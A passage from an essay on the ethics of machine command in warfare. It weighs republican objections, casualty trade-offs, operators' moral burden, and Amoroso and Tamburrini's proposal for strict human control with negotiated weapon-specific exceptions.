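The other objection comes from republican political theory, in which people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Soldiers must obey orders, but their officers answer to courts and elected governments, and soldiers may refuse an order that is clearly unlawful. A rocket crew that receives only coordinates cannot tell whether its order is lawful, so the right to refuse gives it little protection.

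An army could restore some of the protection by giving crews a reason for each order and a human officer they can appeal to. The republican objection is therefore strongest against software that nobody can question. But appeals take time, and an army that adopted machine command for its speed would be tempted to drop them.

Sparrow and Henschke weigh both objections against the soldiers' lives that machine command might save. If a battalion would lose 40 soldiers under human officers and 30 under software, keeping the officers means ten more deaths. It would be hard to tell ten families that their soldiers died so that a person could give the orders. But the calculation also has to include civilians, and losses have to stay lower when an enemy is trying to deceive the software. An army that has tested the software only in exercises does not know that it would save those ten soldiers.

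Keeping people in charge also places a moral burden on them. Alexander argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that human-machine teams entangle operators morally. The pilot in the timber lorry case did not write the software or choose which vehicle it marked, so the decision was only partly hers. She may still feel guilty, because three people died after she approved the strike.

That feeling can be useful, because someone who expects to live with the result has a reason to look carefully. Removing the pilot would spare her the guilt, but the loggers would still be dead and one fewer person would have had a chance to save them. Putting her in that position without enough time or information to judge the target is unfair to her and does little to protect civilians.

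### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini want strict human control to be the default, with agreed exceptions for particular weapons and uses. They reject a single level of control for every weapon because a gun that shoots down mortar shells would be useless under a rule strict enough for attacks in a city, and the looser rule it needs would permit far too much in the city.

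This resembles the American standard, since "appropriate" also varies with the situation. But under the directive, the Pentagon judges what is appropriate, largely in private, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want governments to agree on the exceptions beforehand. A military that wanted less human control would then have to show that its weapon qualifies for an exception.

Their approach handles the earlier examples fairly well. A person would have to examine and approve an attack on a vehicle in a valley where loggers work, while a gun defending an airfield could fire at incoming shells under supervision. However, armed forces could stretch the exceptions, for instance by describing an attack on a distant launcher as defence. Negotiators could make this harder by limiting each exception to a particular weapon, type of target and place. Armed forces with a gun cleared to shoot down shells over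 an airfield would then need separate permission to use it against vehicles on a nearby road.
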